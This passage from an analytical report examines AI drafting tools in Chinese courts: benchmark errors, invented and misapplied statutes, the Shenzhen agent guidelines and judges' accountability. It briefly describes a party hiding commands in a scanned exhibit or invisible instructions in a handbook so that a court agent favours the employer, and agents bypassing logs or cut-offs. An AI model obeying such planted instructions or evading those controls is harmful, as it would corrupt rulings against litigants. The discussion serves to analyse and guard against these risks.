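| farui-plus | 18,510 | 38,740 |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 22,630 | 24,600 |

All five models, which are now outdated, were too generous from the start and became more so. Alibaba's legal model, farui-plus, was the most sensitive, while DeepSeek V2.5's results hardly changed.

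The averages need some caution because a few extreme answers can dominate them. When farui-plus saw the opinion figures, its average answer for workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, went from 37% above the real award to more than 16 times the award, but its average error for service and sales workers fell sharply. It is hard to see why public anger would cause both changes. Xie and colleagues also divide the error after the model saw the figures by the error before, and report ratios in the hundreds or thousands. These ratios are large mostly because the first error can be very small. If the first answer misses by 1 yuan and the second by 500, the ratio is 500, although neither error would matter much in a large claim.

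The design also has a problem. In the first round, the prompt told the model to decide strictly by labour law. In the second, the opinion figures replaced the original judicial context, so part of the change may come from the loss of that instruction. Including comment statistics in a prompt could also reasonably be taken as a signal to use them.

No Chinese court is known to feed Douyin statistics into its software. Xie and colleagues suggest that the comments could more realistically affect a draft if a judge who had read them phrased her request in loaded terms and the model reproduced that tone. They did not test this, but it would be fairly easy to do by wording the same request neutrally and then indignantly.

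### Invented statutes and misapplied ones

These results seem to conflict with what Liu told Yicai about Shenzhen's system in June 2026. He claimed large language models basically do not hallucinate when they retrieve statutes, and that many judges who had used the system reported the same. He gave no error count, and no outside check of the claim appears to exist.

He could well be right about hallucinations. The benchmarks count a citation as wrong when it does not appear in the real judgment, whether the model invented the article or chose a real one that did not fit. Most of them also tested models without retrieval. JuDGE did test retrieval, and there the search supplied real articles, so the remaining errors came largely from choosing the wrong ones. Shenzhen's system could therefore cite only real statutes and still regularly cite the wrong ones. Sprick reports a similar problem in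 LawBench, where models predicted sentences well but did much worse at citing or applying specific articles.

In Ms Tang's dismissal case, one of the two errors is easier for a judge to catch than the other. If the draft cites an article number that the Labour Contract Law does not contain, the judge, her assistant or a simple program can discover this by looking it up, and Tang's lawyer will certainly check. But if the draft correctly quotes the real article that lets an employer dismiss someone for seriously breaking its rules, the judge can discover that nobody showed Tang the handbook only by going back to the file.

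The second error takes longer to find, and the judge has less reason to look for it because everything she can check quickly is correct. Retrieval may even make the error harder to notice. A judge would soon learn to distrust software whose drafts were full of invented articles, but a draft that links each article to its official text looks as though someone has already checked it.

This also limits what judges' feedback can show, because judges can't report a misapplied statute if they overlook it. An invented statute is easier to find, so their reports are reasonable evidence that invented statutes are rare.

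Even if Shenzhen's system misapplied a statute in only one draft out of 50, a judge with 744 cases a year who used it for every judgment would receive about 15 such drafts among more than 700 sound ones. This error rate is hypothetical.

### Testing a system that outsiders cannot use

None of these scores can be used as an error rate for Shenzhen or the national platform. The courts' models should make fewer errors because they have been trained on more legal material and connected to official databases, and because Shenzhen's judges enter their findings before the model writes. But the courts' files are also longer and messier than the summaries in most benchmarks, which should increase errors. The finding most likely to apply to the courts' models is one that several tests share: models write convincing legal prose more reliably than they choose the right article of law. The tests don't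 show whether Faxin has this weakness.

If the Supreme People's Court tested Faxin on these benchmarks, the scores could be misleading, because JuDGE, JurisBench and the labour test all take their cases from the public judgments website, which is also part of Faxin's training material. The model may therefore have been trained on the answers. A fair test would need judgments written after its training ended. Even those are becoming less suitable as reference answers, because a growing number began as machine drafts, and a model could score well by producing text similar to another model's.

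Some checks need no access to the courts' software. A program could scan Shenzhen's published judgments for citations of articles of law that do not exist and compare the rates before and after June 2024. Finding none would support Liu's claim, at least for the judgments that courts publish. To look for misapplied statutes, experienced lawyers could read a random sample from each period without knowing which period each judgment came from. Neither check would show whether the model or the judge made an error, since the court does not release the first drafts.

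The benchmarks also leave out the judge's review, so they cannot show how many of a draft's errors a judge would catch. A court could measure this in a training exercise by giving 100 judges a draft that misapplies a real statute, along with the case file that reveals the mistake, and counting how many correct it.

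## Who answers for a judgment that AI helped to write

A Chinese judge who signs a draft that misapplies a statute is responsible for the mistake, even if an AI model wrote every word. The Supreme People's Court confirmed this in a December 2022 policy and its March 2026 work report, as did the Shenzhen courts in their 2026 guidelines on AI agents. None of these documents sets a penalty for relying too much on AI. A penalty would have to come from the judicial responsibility system, an older rule that makes judges responsible for life for the cases they hear.

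### The 2022 policy and the right to decline

The main text is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which took effect on 8 December 2022. Most of its 20 articles promote AI. Under these articles, courts are to support a list of uses, including drafting judgments, and seek funding for them.

Under Article 5, AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output can serve only as a reference, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. Every user also has the right to decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time. The court issued this article five months after newspapers reported that judges had to consult AI in every case.

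In practice, the right to decline AI help under Article 5 is limited. The judge in Ms Tang's invented dismissal case may write her own reasons. But Tang doesn't operate the software, so she is probably not a "user", and nothing in Article 5 lets her ask for a judgment written without it. The article allows supervisors to use AI output as a reference too, and Article 10 promotes deviation alerts, which are automatic warnings about unusual judgments. A judge can ignore the software's suggestion, but Article 5 doesn't clearly let her stop an alert from reaching her division head. She may also find it hard to refuse a drafting tool if her court assigns cases on the assumption that everyone uses it.

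Article 6 could give judges more help with checking AI output, because it requires someone to explain in plain terms what an AI product does, how well it performs and where its limits lie when a court introduces it. If courts applied this fully, Tang's judge would know how often the software's list of disputed issues leaves one out. No court appears to have published such a figure, and it is unclear whether judges receive one internally. The Supreme People's Court also wants ethics committees, compliance reviews and security assessments to reduce the risks, but it doesn't specify what happens to a court that skips them.

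### What the 2026 work report added

On 9 March 2026 Zhang Jun, the court's president, told the national legislature that only judges can bear judicial responsibility and that AI must keep an "assistive" role. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) presented this as firm opposition to unchecked AI in the courtroom. The Chinese wording quoted by Yicai is more encouraging, because it calls for courts to develop AI-assisted trial systems "actively" as well as steadily and prudently. Caixin's English account omits "actively".

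The wording is probably deliberate. According to Zhu and Finder, people inside the court and outside stakeholders, including senior Party leaders, review the work report. Lower courts will therefore take the passage seriously. But a work report describes the past year's results and the coming year's goals, and a litigant could hardly get a judgment overturned by citing it.

### Shenzhen's guidelines on agents

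Shenzhen's guidelines are much more detailed. Version 1.0, dated May 2026, comes from the city's intermediate court, the Shenzhen big-data institute SRIBD, a Tsinghua University institute and the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong. AsiaNews reported guidelines from the court in April, so there may have been an earlier release. Liu Zhuang, one of the two drafters, also studies the system that the guidelines govern.

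The guidelines set out four principles: AI remains an auxiliary tool, developers fit it to the way judges work, a named person stays responsible for each decision, and case data stay on a closed network. To keep judges responsible, the software must require them to review and confirm its work at the necessary points, and it must record how they reach the decision.

The drafters also list four risks and four prohibitions, which roughly correspond.

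| Risk | Example | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Judges hand over their powers | A judge tells the agent to "generate the judgment" | Agents may not exercise the power to decide |
| Someone corrupts the agent's task | A party hides a command in a scanned exhibit | No data that the court has not vetted |
| The agent departs from procedure | It uses an outside tool with faulty logic | No tools that the court has not approved |
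| The agent gets out of control | One agent's error spreads to others | No bypassing of access limits, logs or automatic cut-offs |

The first risk is essentially over-dependence. According to the guidelines' drafters, a judge might delegate too much because she misjudges what the agent can do or finds delegating convenient. If she lets it assess the evidence and determine the facts as well as write the judgment, the judicial responsibility system becomes a formality, because she answers for a decision she did not really make.

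To keep judges from depending too much on AI, the software must block one-click requests for "judgment suggestions" or conclusions, so Tang's judge could not simply ask it who should win. Agents that work through several steps must stop at each key decision until a person confirms it. These limits are a stronger safeguard than a general statement about responsibility because the court can build them into the software.

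The judge could still confirm each step without thinking much about it. In Tang's case, the software left out her statement that nobody had shown her the staff handbook, and listed two disputed issues instead of three. A judge who clicks "confirm" under that list has followed the procedure but missed the issue that might have decided the case.

Suggestions are also hard to separate from useful analysis. Suppose an agent flags that the company has not proved that Tang saw the handbook. This comes close to recommending a ruling for Tang, but a mistaken judge needs that warning. A cautious developer might block it, and might also stop the model from drafting reasons for both outcomes, which is a safeguard against entrenching the judge's first view.

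The ban on unvetted data has a similar drawback. In principle, the court may not feed an agent raw litigation documents. Software must first extract their contents into a structured form, which helps keep out hidden commands. Otherwise, a company could add invisible instructions to its handbook to make the agent favour the employer. But if the extraction drops Tang's line about the handbook, the agent cannot recover it, and the judge would have to open the original statement to find it.

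The guidelines do not name a penalty or an enforcement body. SRIBD's English summary, *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, describes them as a reference and roadmap. Shenzhen's court can apply them to its own software, but courts elsewhere are free to ignore them.

| Text | Addressed to | Force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Opinions | All courts, and developers of court AI | National policy, which courts normally follow | None named |
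| 2026 work report | The national legislature | Statement of results and goals | None |
| 2026 agent guidelines | Judges, court staff and developers | Reference and guidance | None named |
| Judicial responsibility system | Judges | Binding | Discipline for deliberate breaches, or for gross negligence with serious consequences |

In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court was discussing draft rules on AI-assisted adjudication that could turn some of these limits into duties. The court had already issued guidance in September on lawsuits about AI, but that guidance deals with AI used by others, not by the courts. Lv (2026), in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, lists deepfakes, personal data, price discrimination and self-driving cars among its main subjects, none of which would help Tang.

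### Whether lifelong responsibility makes judges check

Supporters of court AI, including Liu, rely heavily on the judicial responsibility system in their arguments. According to Yicai, the Shenzhen court told a provincial meeting in February 2025 that judges review, revise and decide at every stage, and that this prevents "machine judging". On this view, judges have good reason to read the case file because they may have to defend the judgment twenty years later.

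The strength of that reason depends on how likely a missed error is to lead to discipline. Suppose a judge signs 744 AI drafts a year, Shenzhen's reported average caseload, and that 15 of them misapply a statute. A proper check takes 20 minutes per draft:

744 × 20 minutes = 248 hours a year

That is about an eighth of a 2,000-hour working year. Suppose also that, if she skips the check, the losing parties get three of the 15 judgments overturned, and that investigators find gross negligence in one of every 100 overturned judgments. Her risk of discipline is then about 3% a year, which adds up over a 30-year career:

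1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

Most judges would take a risk like that seriously. But if investigators find gross negligence in only one of every 1,000 overturned judgments, the risk falls to 0.3% a year, or about 9% over a career. A judge might well accept that risk to save 248 hours a year.

The lower figure looks more realistic. Even if all 995 local court staff disciplined in 2025 had been judges, they would make up about 0.8% of the roughly 120,000 judges, and most were presumably disciplined for something more serious than trusting a draft. So lifelong responsibility probably gives judges only a weak reason to check drafts, compared with the pressure to finish cases.

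Appeals may matter more than discipline. Lim and Akdemir's comparison of AI in Chinese and common-law courts, *Same Words, Different Worlds* (2026), lists reversal rates among the measures that affect Chinese judges' performance reviews. In the example, three reversals a year would show up in the judge's next review, while she might never be disciplined. This gives her a reason to check the cases that a party is likely to appeal. It does little for Mr Fang, the invented borrower whose payment of 56,000 yuan the software read as 5,600, if he never realises that the court ordered him to pay too much.

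Critics also object that being responsible for a judgment doesn't help a judge find errors in it. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that people must already know the right answer to spot a language model's mistake. Their claim is too strong for an error like the one in Fang's case, which a judge can find by checking the bank statement, but it is closer to the truth for an omission like the one in Tang's.

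A judge also needs time to look for errors, and court leaders have more control over her caseload than she does. Neither the 2022 Opinions nor the Shenzhen guidelines limit how many AI drafts a judge may sign in a day. A court can therefore raise her caseload, which leaves her less time to check each draft, and still hold her fully responsible for every one.

### Blame for a system the judge did not design

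Suppose the program that misread Fang's payment makes the same mistake with every statement from his bank, and ten judges each sign a wrong judgment. Each judge should have checked, but the developer wrote the faulty program, and the court bought it and presumably tested it. Zheng Xi proposes technical standards and data-security duties for the companies that build court AI. The 2022 Opinions call for a mechanism to investigate responsibility for the ethical risks of AI, but do not specify whether it should investigate judges, court leaders or companies.

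The Shenzhen guidelines go slightly further by making a court's technical and trial-management departments jointly responsible for approving an agent's tools. The departments must test a tool before judges use it and reassess it regularly afterwards. This gives someone other than the judge a duty to find faults, but the guidelines don't make the departments answer for a judgment that a faulty tool helped to produce.

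There is a good argument for leaving the judge fully responsible. If she could share the blame with the software, she would have an excuse for signing without reading, and Fang would have to work out whom to complain about. Wu and Lin found reason to worry about such excuses in Shanghai. But a court can answer for its software without relieving the judge of any responsibility. It could hold her responsible for the judgment, and its leaders responsible for the tool's error rate and for giving judges enough time to check. The present rules cover the judge's responsibility much more clearly than the leaders'.

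There appears to be no publicly known case of a Chinese judge being disciplined over an AI-assisted judgment. This is weak evidence that judges are using AI carefully, because errors may go unnoticed, a court may deal with them quietly, or a disciplinary decision may not mention the software. China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026) reports that at a seminar in Shanghai on 9 September 2026, the law professor Shi Jingxia cited a case in which AI-generated judicial decisions were wrong. The article does not report where this happened or what happened to the judge.

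Without a decided case, it is also unclear whether signing a draft without opening the file counts as gross negligence. Judges would learn much more from a published decision or a rule with examples than from another statement that they are responsible.

### What supervisors see and the parties do not

The software's records could show how carefully a judge worked. If the software produces a draft at 10:00 and the judge signs it at 10:01, she can't have checked much. But by most accounts, these records are available only inside the courts.

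Lim and Akdemir argue that "transparency" means different things in different legal systems. In common-law countries it is supposed to let the parties understand and contest a decision, while in China it lets superiors see what judges are doing. Their main example is Faxin 2.0, a 2020 tool that suggests similar cases and predates the language model of the same name. If a judge drafts a damages award outside the range in similar cases, the tool issues an alert, records it under her account and queues the case for a superior's review. It also records each search she makes and each suggestion she accepts or overrides. The parties get the judgment and its ordinary reasons, but they don't learn about the alert, the suggested range or any effect of the internal review on the result.

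Lim and Akdemir report alerts and records in a system launched in 2020, but they cite a court white paper from 2019, which may describe plans or an earlier version. Still, their account fits the 2022 Opinions, in which the Supreme People's Court requires AI systems to be open to review by the "relevant responsible" bodies and does not mention the parties.

How the records affect over-dependence depends on what supervisors look for in them. If supervisors look for judges who sign drafts within seconds, judges will have a reason to read more, but if they look for judges who override suggestions, the records will add to the pressure to conform that deviation alerts already create. Lim and Akdemir also mention the opposite problem, in which judges reject good recommendations to prove their independence, but that seems less likely where a superior can see every override.

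Common-law courts don't always live up to their own ideal. An American court sentenced Eric Loomis using a risk score from the program COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence even though the developer kept the program's method secret. The Supreme Court found statistics on the program's overall accuracy sufficient. But Loomis at least knew about the score and could appeal over it, whereas Tang might never find out that a model had listed the issues in her case.

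The appeal court may not know either. The 2022 Opinions and the Shenzhen guidelines require AI-assisted work to be traceable, but neither requires the trial court to send it the records with the case file. Shenzhen's district courts also use the same system as the intermediate court that hears their appeals. If the software misses Tang's line about the handbook at trial, it may miss it again when it summarises her case on appeal. Her lawyer can prevent this by making the handbook the main ground of appeal, if the lawyer has noticed the omission.

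### Disclosure by litigants and by courts

In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court, a specialised court in Fujian province, ruled on a lawyer's use of AI in a civil case and required full disclosure of AI use. It then issued trial guidelines on how participants in litigation may use AI, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. As of August 2025, China had no national regulation specifically on AI in court proceedings. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they probably don't cover a drafting tool on a court's internal network.

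No equivalent national duty appears to require judges to tell the parties that AI helped with a judgment. There is some reason to treat judges and lawyers differently, because a lawyer's filing may contain invented cases that the judge or the other side must find, whereas a judge is supposed to have checked her own text before anyone else sees it. But the lawyer is also supposed to have checked the filing, so a party may reasonably ask why a signature is enough assurance from a judge with 744 cases if it is not enough from a lawyer.

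Like China, other jurisdictions put this burden on litigants. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, requires them to disclose AI use in preparing evidence and expert reports. California, though, also requires courts that use generative AI to adopt policies on its transparent use.

At the Shanghai seminar organised by the Supreme People's Court, Huang Meiling of the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law said that parties should learn what AI did in their case and be able to challenge unreliable output, with protection for trade secrets. Wu Jinshui, president of the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court, also called for "algorithmic transparency" while describing a system that sends judges real-time alerts. China Daily doesn't report whether he meant transparency for the parties or for court leaders. If Lim and Akdemir are right, the two speakers may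 have agreed less than they seemed to.

John Thomas, who heads Qatar's international court, questioned how far court documents and judgments should reveal the use of AI. He wanted international standards for arbitration so that losing parties could not misuse the issue to resist enforcement. In ordinary courts too, a borrower who plainly owes money could appeal solely because the judgment mentions AI, and delay payment by months.

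A court could avoid much of this by showing the parties the software's output before it decides. In Fang's case it could send both sides the list of fields that the software extracted, and Fang would probably notice at once that his 56,000 yuan had become 5,600. In Tang's case it could send the list of disputed issues and ask what was missing. Neither party would need to understand the model. An appeal could then be based on a specific error, and AI's involvement alone would not be enough. This would take up some of the time that the software saves, and it would work less well for people without lawyers, who may not see why a list matters.

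The seminar dealt with international commercial disputes, in which companies can often choose another country's court or an arbitrator. Chinese courts that want these cases have a reason to offer the companies better safeguards. Tang cannot choose another court, so she may wait a long time for any safeguards promised to foreign companies.

### Fewer published judgments

Outsiders have to rely on published judgments, and courts now publish far fewer than they used to. Yicai gives the number put online each year.

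| Year | Judgments published (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 9.7 |
| 2025 | 11.0 |

Publication of judgments fell by about 74% between 2020 and 2023, and in 2025 it was still only 57% of the 2020 level. In January 2024, the courts opened a national database of judgments that only court staff can search, on an internal network.

The Supreme People's Court counted 36.2 million matters as concluded in 2025, and courts published about 30 documents that year for every 100 matters concluded. The ratio is rough because some matters end without a judgment, others produce several documents, and some published documents come from earlier years. How courts choose which judgments to publish matters more for checking AI. If they hold back the badly reasoned ones, a search of the public website for misapplied statutes would make AI-assisted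 judgments look better than they are.

Even if courts published every judgment, as Liu proposes, readers would not know which parts a model had written. A short standard note on each judgment could identify those parts. Researchers could then compare the reversal rates of judgments with and without AI-written reasons, after allowing for the type of case.

### How far the public trusts AI in court

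In a 2025 survey reported by Yicai, fewer than one in five Chinese internet users trusted language models in the justice system. Yicai does not give the sample size or the exact question. Liu attributes some of the distrust to a mistaken belief that the AI decides cases by itself.

The wording of a survey question could greatly affect the answers. Zhang and Xu collect surveys, mostly from outside China, in which 70% of the public supported AI in auxiliary functions but only 2% had high trust in language models for key decisions. Those figures come from different studies and don't describe Chinese opinion, but they suggest that many people distinguish between helping a judge and deciding a case. A Chinese survey could ask separately about transcribing a hearing, listing the disputed issues and writing the reasons. The answers on the last two would be the most useful, since the courts describe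 both as assistance.

Some of the distrust may also be justified. People who know that a judge signs every judgment may still doubt that the judge has time to read the draft. The courts could address that doubt by publishing figures on how many errors judges catch, but they have not done so.

### Judges who use commercial chatbots

Liu's most practical argument for court AI is that it can replace judges' private use of commercial models such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT. He told Yicai that such use risks hallucinations and leaks of personal information.

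His case is strong on confidentiality. A judge who pastes Tang's statement into a commercial chatbot sends Tang's personal details to a company, while Shenzhen's system keeps them inside the court and leaves records for later review. The 2022 Opinions require court AI to protect secrets and personal data, and ban AI products that break the law. But a court would have trouble detecting a judge who asks an anonymous question on her own phone.

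The case is weaker on over-dependence. A judge who uses a chatbot without permission knows that nobody has approved it, so she may check its answers more carefully. She could be less careful with software that carries the court's authority. An official system also reaches judges who would never have used a chatbot, and exposes them all to the same faults. Liu doesn't report how many judges use commercial models or what they use them for, so it is hard to tell whether the court's system mainly replaces risky private use or adds new use.

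The court's AI agents may not replace the private use of AI that matters most. The Shenzhen guidelines forbid these agents from suggesting who should win, so a judge who wants a suggestion still has a reason to ask a commercial chatbot.
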